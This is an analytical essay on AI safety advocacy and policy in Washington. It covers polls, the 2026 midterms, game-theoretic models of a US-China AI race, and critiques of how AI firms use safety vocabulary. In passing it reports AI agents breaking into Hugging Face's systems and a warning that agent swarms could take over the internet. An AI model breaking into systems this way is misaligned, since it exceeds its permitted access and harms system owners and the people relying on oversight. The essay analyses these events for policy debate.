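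Advocacy also played a part in the resignation. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Researchers at safety nonprofits quickly spread his statements. Cruz and Sacks shared posts asking whether he had coordinated with such groups, and Taylor Budowich, who runs an organisation that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Nothing in these accounts shows that anyone else planned the resignation. But a network of experienced advocates could help turn his decision into national news, so events and advocacy are not separate explanations here.

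The Wall Street Journal reported little sign that Congress would pass a law regulating AI models. The flurry of activity is good evidence that lawmakers were alarmed, but much weaker evidence that they had changed how they would vote.

### Going to the public

Other advocates tried to pressure Washington from outside. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. By September 2026 the institute had held what its president, Anthony Aguirre, called a "pro-human assembly" in Washington. Scripps News reported that the assembly brought together people as politically far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. It produced the Pro-Human Declaration, which more than a million people have signed.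 Its principles range from telling people when they are talking to an AI system to keeping AI under meaningful human control.

Aguirre told Scripps that before developers build a system, they should have to show "someone who can say no" that they can control it. That amounts to a licensing requirement, which the institute had left out of its March 2025 submission to the White House. He also rejected the argument about China, saying that neither country gains from an out-of-control system. The institute, which had earlier appealed to the presidency's interest in its own power, was now openly asking for what the White House had refused.

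A popular movement can demand more than an adviser can, because it doesn't depend on officials' goodwill. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued in 2026 that AI safety had relied for too long on private meetings between researchers, executives and policymakers. It called on advocates to join people who were already angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Some prominent figures had begun to do so. In February, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who had mostly ignored the general public for years, met Sanders at their offices. But a March protest outside Anthropic drew only a few dozen to a couple of hundred people.

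Leicht opposed this plan too. He told Transformer that a movement serving everyone's concerns might drop extinction risk, which mattered most to its founders. Policies that draw crowds, such as stopping data centres, may also do little about dangerous models. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress would act on AI in any case, and that organised groups would decide what it did. McCoy's argument looks stronger after the elections, but Leicht's objection still applies to any laws that result.

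Public hostility to AI came before Mythos, so the model can't have created it. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Democrats had won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI in that November's elections. A poll for the public relations firm Edelman found that only 17% of Americans wanted more use of AI in everyday life. In January 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, gave voters four words or phrases for AI, and 36% chose "a big threat" while 8% chose "exciting".

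Public pressure probably explains the fight over state laws better than anything else. In July 2025, long before the public had heard of Mythos, the Senate voted to let states keep their AI laws, for reasons that had little to do with national security. Senator Chris Murphy's explanation to Weigel was that people "want to be protected from abuse", and Republicans who opposed banning these laws cited states' rights, families and jobs.

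### Which messages persuade people?

If framing matters, different messages should change public opinion by different amounts. The ideal study would randomly assign Americans to a message about security, China, jobs or children, and compare how much each one changed their support for regulation. No such experiment seems to have been published, though each existing study covers part of the question.

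AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closest to testing the security framing. The institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. It was lowest for testing the most capable models for national security risks, in a question that mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear attacks. The result shows only that the security version was popular and had no obvious advantage. The low ranking may not mean that security is the weakest argument to use with voters, because the eight questions described different policies and differed in format. Five made people choose between two policies, and three asked whether they supported or opposed one.

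Respondents preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, though they preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%. The widest party gap in the survey was on export controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and two partners tested what would move people to act, using a sample of 1,063. The centre's *From catastrophic to concrete* reports that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. An earlier poll found much the same, but the two studies are not fully independent because one of the partners, the Seismic Foundation, ran that poll. The ranking gives the public campaigners some support, but a message that brings people to a protest might still be wrong for a defence committee.

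Focus groups provide evidence of how events and messages work together. Engagious, a research firm, played messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. Most voters already supported regulation, according to the AI Policy Institute's survey, and the groups also liked six specific policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Making a catastrophe seem plausible was harder. In the first round, in late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. For the second round, in August, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

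Most participants had never heard of the break-in, so it changed their minds only after someone explained it to them clearly. The researchers had also rewritten other parts of the script between rounds, and they published no sample size or percentages, so the size of the effect is unknown. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, and some conservative men feared that American rules would not bind China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which advocates had mostly avoided proposing to a Republican administration.

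Poll results on AI competition with China depend heavily on whether people have to choose between safety and US leadership. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House's picture of a race for dominance. But in April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* found that most voters would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar preference from a poll funded by a coalition of artists' groups. A 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, however, found that the prospect of China leading in AI could soften support for restrictions. Voters seem to want America to lead, but many care more about safety when the two conflict.

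Voters are divided on international cooperation. Fox News found in May 2026 that 51% of 1,002 registered voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted to act alone, with six in ten Democrats on one side and six in ten Republicans on the other. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a clearer preference for international rules across seven countries. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented policies whose features vary at random. This works well for measuring which rules people prefer, but it doesn't compare the arguments for those rules.

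### AI in the November elections

The AI industry's critics claimed the November results as a mandate. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with influencing important races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes how Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used the issue to defeat Republicans. Representative Greg Casar, who with Sanders had introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, called the results an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake.

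The groups that spent on AI policy had more mixed results. Public First, which Amodei and other supporters of stricter rules help fund, spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal rules and whose funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of its 48 candidates won.

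The second record looks better, but many of those candidates were in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political fund, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite but only ten of the 18 that were competitive. Public First spent $15 million to help Alex Bores, who had written New York's frontier AI law, but he lost his primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Money alone was evidently not enough for either side to prevail.

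In exit polls, two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cites polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But people often call an issue important when a pollster asks them about it, and *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted days before the vote that AI did not yet rank high among the issues deciding it. Democrats were also winning for reasons unrelated to AI.

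Voters who object to data centres because of electricity bills aren't necessarily asking for AI to be tested for biological risks. But some of the winners do want tests of this kind. Public First backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed legislation on evaluating AI for nuclear risks, so popular pressure and the security argument can help the same candidate.

### How much the dates can prove

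The November elections came too late to have produced the June order, and Coxon came too late to have inspired the July bills. But fear of the elections may have influenced politicians months earlier. Platformer reported that the public backlash over data centres was already setting the administration against its own voters in May. The timing alone can't distinguish the effect of that fear from the effect of alarm about Mythos.

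People also have to decide whether an event is a security matter, a company's mistake or nothing much. The NSA hardly needed advocates to recognize AI that breaks into computers as a national security concern, and officials would probably have reacted to Mythos without the reframing. The Hugging Face break-in was more open to interpretation. RAND's exercises and the hearing before the House China committee had already given some officials a way to think about uncontrolled agents, so the security argument may have had more influence on how they interpreted that incident, though no official has publicly said that it did.

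The strongest case that the reframing moved Washington therefore comes from 2025. Arguments from groups such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy may have helped save the government's testing staff before Mythos made the staff useful. But nobody has shown why Lutnick kept CAISI. He may have wanted it to compare American and Chinese models, or he may have kept it because AI companies found it convenient to deal with one federal office.

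Better evidence may exist in government files. Early drafts of the June order would show whether officials had copied language from advocates' submissions, and emails from the spring of 2025 might show who argued for keeping CAISI. Calendars would show whether groups that had adopted security language got more meetings than those that had not. Even with those records, it would be hard to detect a belief that an official had picked up gradually over a year of briefings and then acted on in a single week in May, when a model caused widespread alarm.

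## Does the national security argument make the race with China worse?

The advocates' message may have had an effect they didn't want. People who tell a president that AI could determine whether the country survives usually want him to be careful with it, but he may conclude that the country has to get it first. An official can accept the claim that advanced AI will be enormously powerful and ignore the accompanying claim that its developers may be unable to control it.

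If AI will decide the balance of power, coming second looks intolerable, and a three-month safety test looks like giving China three months to catch up. Chinese officials who hear Americans make this argument have a reason to hurry too, and if they do, Americans become convinced that the race was real all along.

Some official bodies had reached the first conclusion before the second Trump administration took office. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, saw this as a sign that such ideas were gaining influence. But they thought the dominant view in Washington was still that the US should keep a general technological lead, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

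### A model of two states that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

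A team scores 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's project succeeds, it scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the view of an official who believes a Chinese victory would end American freedom.

Suppose the two teams are the United States and China, each knows the other's capability, and the United States is ahead by Δ. To win, China would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the American level, so its expected payoff would also be just below s − Δ. If it let the United States win, its expected payoff would be s(1 − e). China therefore has no reason to overtake if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The United States can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without giving China a reason to overtake, or complete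 safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the American lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the Americans chose a safety level of 0.5, China could win with a level just under 0.2. China would then face a more than 80% risk of disaster, but it would still prefer this to an American success, which it values at 0. To keep China from overtaking them, the Americans have to cut their safety level to 0.3. If enmity falls to 0.5, they can keep it at 0.6, because China then expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it races or not.

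| American lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | American safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Halving enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead does. Advocates who support export controls want to increase the lead. If the arguments they use to win support for the controls double enmity from 0.5 to 1, and the controls double the lead from 0.3 to 0.6, the risk stays at 40%.

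Mistaken beliefs about a rival's position can also raise the risk. If the real lead is 0.6 but American officials think it is only 0.2, at full enmity they will cut safety to 0.2 and accept an 80% risk of disaster, when a 40% risk would have kept them ahead. This goes slightly beyond the original model, in which teams may lack information but don't have false information.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that accurate information can also increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity, and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team has a clear reason to skimp on safety if it knows its rival is close behind, but without that information it can't tell whether skimping would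 help. This complicates the case made by groups that asked for more spying on foreign AI projects, though better intelligence could also correct an exaggerated fear.

The model simplifies the race by assuming that there is one finishing line and one winner, and that nobody can stop racing. It also assumes that precautions always slow developers down, which is doubtful if customers and generals won't use AI systems they don't trust. The modeller chooses the level of enmity, so the model can show what would happen if advocates raised it but provides no evidence that they did.

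### A race that nobody should want to win

Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of Oxford, argue against racing from its supporters' own assumptions. These supporters believe that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these beliefs are true, the winner has to survive three dangers.

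The first danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, as supporters of MAIM also expect. The United States could avoid an attack if China hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but something so large would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would also increase the chances of a crisis over Taiwan turning into a war.

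If AI improved gradually, other countries could copy each advance, and the leader's advantage would probably never become decisive. The argument for racing therefore works only if AI improves extremely fast, which would also leave the least time to develop ways of keeping it under control.

The last danger is that winning the race could end liberal democracy in the United States, even if protecting it was the reason for racing. A system that could overpower the Chinese army could also overpower Congress and the courts, so the few people who controlled it would be in a good position to carry out a coup.

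Katzke and Futerman conclude that the US and China face a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to race only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. In their example of a trust dilemma, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If the other side holds back with probability p, a country that also holds back has an expected payoff of 10p, while one that races has an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is the better choice if p is more than one in nine, or about 11%, so even fairly weak inspections could give each side enough confidence to hold back.

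This optimistic result depends heavily on what officials think a lone winner would get. If they value it at 9 instead of 2, they need to be more than 50% confident that the other side will hold back before doing so themselves. Above 10, racing is always better and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Telling officials that AI brings lasting dominance encourages them to value winning more, while telling them that even the winner might lose control encourages them to value it less. Critics of the national security argument can therefore object to the first message and welcome the second.

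Katzke and Futerman also probably underestimate how hard inspections would be. Arms control works best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't part of everyday economic life. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need the very largest data centres. But companies use such data centres to develop and run commercial AI, and they could move towards superintelligence one product at a time. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

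*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute is a co-author, so the paper is not independent of the advocates.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the claim that countries must give up safety rules to win the race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules seriously slow companies down, and getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

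As evidence against a lasting lead, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This suggests that a country shouldn't permanently give up oversight for an advantage it might keep only for months, although the figure, like Stanford's for 2026, doesn't measure the lead in months.

His evidence that rules can help innovation is weaker, because much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. That research doesn't show what a 90-day test would cost an AI developer, though cleaner cars may have been good for the car industry.

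On the third assumption, Abiri argues that deregulation would help adversaries spread propaganda, give more people access to biological weapons, and eventually lead someone to deploy AI that nobody can control. These are largely the dangers that safety advocates describe to defence officials. Abiri uses this national security argument to call for stronger regulation, so security arguments don't have to favour faster AI development.

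### How much of the race is imagined?

Katzke, Futerman and Abiri don't deny that countries may race, but other critics think Americans have imagined much of the race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI, calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based on research he co-wrote. He fears that belief in the story could make it come true.

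The evidence that China's government isn't racing to build AGI is fairly strong. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Chinese officials have compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, and they mainly want factories, hospitals and other institutions to use it. They also haven't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require.

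There is little evidence that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first, and this is the claim that makes a few months' delay sound like a threat to national survival. Public plans don't prove what a government is doing in secret, however. Chinese companies are clearly competing with American ones, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

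American companies have for years cited the race with China when seeking government funding or opposing regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that California's Senate Bill 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

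The two criticisms lead to different policies. If the race is real but self-defeating, neither country can safely stop alone, so they need an agreement with inspections. If it is largely imagined, the United States could slow down without an agreement. The criticisms also conflict over how China sees AI. Katzke and Futerman expect China to consider war because they assume it understands what superintelligence would mean, whereas the Chinese officials in Transformer's account seem to have much more ordinary plans. The truth may be in between, with companies in real competition and governments not yet racing, though they could start if each keeps expecting the other to.

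### What Washington said when AI executives asked to slow down

In September 2026, politicians had to respond to a public request for restraint when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve AI so that safety work could keep up. Amodei was persuaded because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

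Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He did not want to halt training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have learned much from the weak models of the time, but he wrote that researchers could now make good use of even an extra year or two.

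Trump responded the next day that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). A day later, he said that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China."

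Neither Trump nor Johnson ruled out all safeguards. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reported that Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation, without giving details, and that Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures". David Sacks instead told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. WYSO reported that he also suspected them of worrying about lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

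The episode supports the critics' fear in one respect, since the president and the speaker both used national security as a reason not to slow down. But their words sounded more like the AI industry's than the advocates'. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI had run a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks. Advocates who form alliances like this can't easily control whether a president remembers the part of the message about safety or the part about winning.

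### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei partly accepted the politicians' point about China. He wrote that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If Americans slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible so that democracies could slow down without falling behind. Anthropic, the company he runs, has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and warned against giving China access to American computing power.

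The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this reasoning, because a team with a larger lead can be more careful. But it also suggests that a government that insists on restricting its rival can increase enmity as well as its lead. China did not take the proposal as a friendly gesture. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development". This reaction is unsurprising, because the person offering to slow down together also wanted to keep China permanently behind.

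Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, wrote in ChinaTalk that several people she met on a trip to Washington told her stricter controls on China would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead of China was far enough, none of them had a clear answer. The policies she saw implied that a larger lead was always better, in which case the time to slow down might never come.

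She thinks anxiety prevents people from reaching an answer. When tests show that China is behind, people find another area where it seems strong, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for missing chips. People also worry about Chinese scientists going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

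Qian has found a weakness in the case for waiting, but she hasn't shown that no lead could satisfy officials. Officials could answer her by naming a lead that would be enough, such as nine months, and promising to use any extra time for testing. If they refuse to name one, her explanation looks more convincing.

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who say pacing would let China win misjudge what Beijing can do, much as many Americans misjudged Soviet missile strength in the late 1950s. They believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful.

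The comparison is a good one. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning it was ahead, which also supports Qian. But an imaginary AI gap may be harder to disprove, because satellites can't photograph algorithms. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) had already warned about exaggerated claims of an "AI gap" with China, citing the AI expert Missy Cummings on how easily a country could fake progress.

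Other writers tried to calculate how much an American slowdown would narrow the gap with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They learn from American models, methods and published research, so if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow. If following closely is worth six months of progress to China, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

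According to the article, the effect would be less favourable if Washington limited the computing power that companies could use. The companies would then lose some, but probably not all, of their lead.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) also thinks the US has a large enough lead to slow down. He argues that its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this advantage will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. He considers the possibility that export controls fail, or that China pools its computing power and American companies can't. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules advocates actually propose would reduce the American advantage by only about 1–2%.

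These estimates come from people who mostly want more caution, and nobody has tested them. Still, they challenge Johnson's view that any slowdown is a way to lose, because the risk would depend on the type of slowdown and how much of the lead it used up.

An American developer's most important competitor may be another American company rather than China. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so each is the other's closest rival. In the model, the distance to the nearest rival determines how much the leader skimps on safety. Enmity is presumably much lower between two companies than between two governments, but the companies are also much closer in capability. An agreement between them could therefore make a big difference even without China's cooperation.

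### The case for the advocates

American rivalry with China is much older than the advocates' change of language. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion dates the change in American policy to Trump's first term and says the Biden administration largely continued it. The idea of an AI race spread after China published its national AI plan in 2017. By the time the advocates sent in their recommendations for the AI Action Plan, two months after Trump's January 2025 order on American dominance, policymakers in Washington already believed in the race.

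This defends the groups that changed their language after the 2024 election better than it defends the AI safety community as a whole. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that traced the chip controls of October 2022 to several officials, including Jason Matheny, who had once researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy had funded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where some of these officials had worked, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Worry about AGI was one reason for the controls. So some people who feared AI had been helping to shape policy towards China for years, although the controls were meant to slow a rival down, not to speed up American companies.

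Advocates can also reply that security officials negotiate with rivals as well as compete with them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed to limit missiles in 1972, without having to trust each other or stop being rivals. A defence official who thinks that an uncontrolled AI system could start a war has a strong reason to want a hotline to Beijing, and some of the people who brought loss of control to Washington's attention recommended talks. In August 2025 Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND found that the United States and China had some shared interests in dealing with advanced AI, even as they competed.

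Trump's behaviour in September 2026 supports this defence, because it shows that a president who believed that whoever wins AI wins could still see a use for talking to China. On 25 September, less than two weeks after his remarks in Ireland, the United States announced an AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping, and Beijing's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

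The agreement was modest, though. A channel for incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an AI agent attacked the wrong country's computers, but it doesn't make anyone slow down. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. In the middle of that month, Washington tightened its rules on the computing power that Chinese companies could rent abroad. So far the talks haven't reduced the competition.

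### Whose words changed the pace?

Blaming advocates for a faster race would require showing that AI development would have been slower without their warnings. Companies had many other reasons to hurry, including revenue, investors and competition with one another. The companies also spread the message about China more widely than any safety group could. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal.

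The clearest reported example of American rhetoric causing harm involves an official document, the Action Plan of July 2025. When it appeared, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there pointed to the plan's opening line, which says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is one anecdote, and it concerns a government document. To make their case against the safety advocates, critics need similar evidence about them, such as Chinese planning documents or speeches that cite American safety groups as a reason to hurry.

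In the United States, the best evidence would come from decisions about how much time to allow for safety testing. Records might show that an official or a company shortened a test after a briefing that presented AI as a contest for survival, and researchers could check whether an advocate, a company or another official gave the briefing. They could also run an experiment in which defence officials decide how long to delay a powerful American model for testing. Before deciding, one group would read that an uncontrolled AI system threatens everyone, a second that it threatens the United States, and a third that China might build superintelligence first. If the second group allowed as much time as the first and only the third allowed less, talk of winning a race would be a more likely cause of haste than the national security framing itself.

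## Which harms drop out when risk means security?

Other critics worry less about the AI race than about the people a security argument leaves out. Suppose a landlord's software rejects qualified Black applicants more often than qualified white ones. This seriously harms those families, but it involves no enemy attack on the United States and can continue for years without ever looking like an emergency. An official who ranks AI risks by how much they endanger the state will put this one near the bottom or leave it to another department.

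### Six harms that fit badly

Discrimination usually happens one decision at a time, and ordinary civil rights law already offers a remedy, so it doesn't require exceptional measures. The British and American testing institutes both left discrimination out when they changed their names. The Center for Democracy & Technology still pursues the issue in Washington, and some states are also acting on it. Illinois, for example, has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants.

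Surveillance by one's own government fits a security argument even worse, because in such an argument the government is the protector. Advocates can point to Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs as a misuse of AI, but an American agency that buys similar tools may be part of their audience. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told a House subcommittee in June that governments must not adopt powerful AI without clear safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*).

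Concern about job loss conflicts with the argument that testing strengthens the country by speeding up AI adoption, because companies adopt AI partly to replace workers. Labour unions and Senator Bernie Sanders have pressed the issue.

A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm doesn't threaten the state either, though politicians in both parties tend to react strongly to such cases. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned that they would hold AI companies responsible for harm to children. California now requires operators of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.

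Consumer deception fits the security framing when criminals are responsible, and Britain's AI Security Institute studies AI-assisted fraud. Exaggerated product claims by legitimate companies fall to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state consumer protection offices.

A security argument can make the concentration of private power worse, because a company that looks essential to beating China is harder to break up or regulate. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says that talk of an AI arms race was a key argument against a federal data protection law, a set of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. It thinks the leading companies are becoming too strategically important for the government to let them fail. The companies lobbied against those bills in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the arms race argument defeated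 them. The security argument has also cost some companies money, because export controls closed part of the Chinese market to Nvidia.

### What safety means to an engineer

Two of the institute's researchers, Khlaaf and Myers West, go further and argue that the arms race argument harms security itself. They write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and AI safety organisations took over the vocabulary of safety engineering and changed its meaning.

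To an engineer, safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or important assets in the setting where someone will use it. AI developers often use the word for alignment, or for tests of a model's capabilities. A model can do well on both and still be unsafe in a given job. If it translates intercepted phone calls for an army, its safety depends on how often it mistranslates a call and what the army does as a result.

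Khlaaf and Myers West say that two other terms have also changed meaning in AI. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Someone other than the developer has already decided what counts as acceptable. They say Google DeepMind's framework instead uses the safety case to set targets, so the developer helps set the standard it then has to meet. Red-teaming in cybersecurity is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one, but in AI it has come to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

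They think this made it easy for politicians to dismiss safety. In his Paris speech, Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" but also called for reliable power plants, which are reliable largely because of safety engineering.

### How many deaths are acceptable?

Khlaaf and Myers West use nuclear power as their main example of how to set a standard. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found the formal analysis of technological risk during the Cold War. He distinguished the risk a society is willing to bear from the threshold above which someone must act. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and a design target of 10⁻⁸.

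If all 340 million Americans faced the upper limit, about 34,000 would die each year. At the design target, three or four would. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote converts the target to 0.1 deaths per million people a year, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million.)

Engineers use such limits to work out how reliable each protective measure must be. They often grade these measures by safety integrity level, as in this table. The last column restates the failure rates as counts.

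| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Failures in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Suppose that, 100 times a year, the AI agent that disconnects infected machines at a military base is about to disconnect one that is keeping a hospital patient alive. A separate check is supposed to stop it, and each time the check fails, a patient dies. If the base will accept one such death in a century, the check can fail at most once in 10,000 uses (100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 deaths a year), which is the boundary between levels 3 and 4. To show with 95% confidence that the check is this reliable, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure.

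AI developers seldom report anything comparable. Reflection AI reports that its Beam model failed to refuse about 11% of harmful requests, a failure rate too high for even level 1. The comparison is loose, since most harmful answers don't kill anyone. But that looseness supports the engineers' complaint, because a refusal rate doesn't measure risk until someone specifies who is using the model and what happens when it fails.

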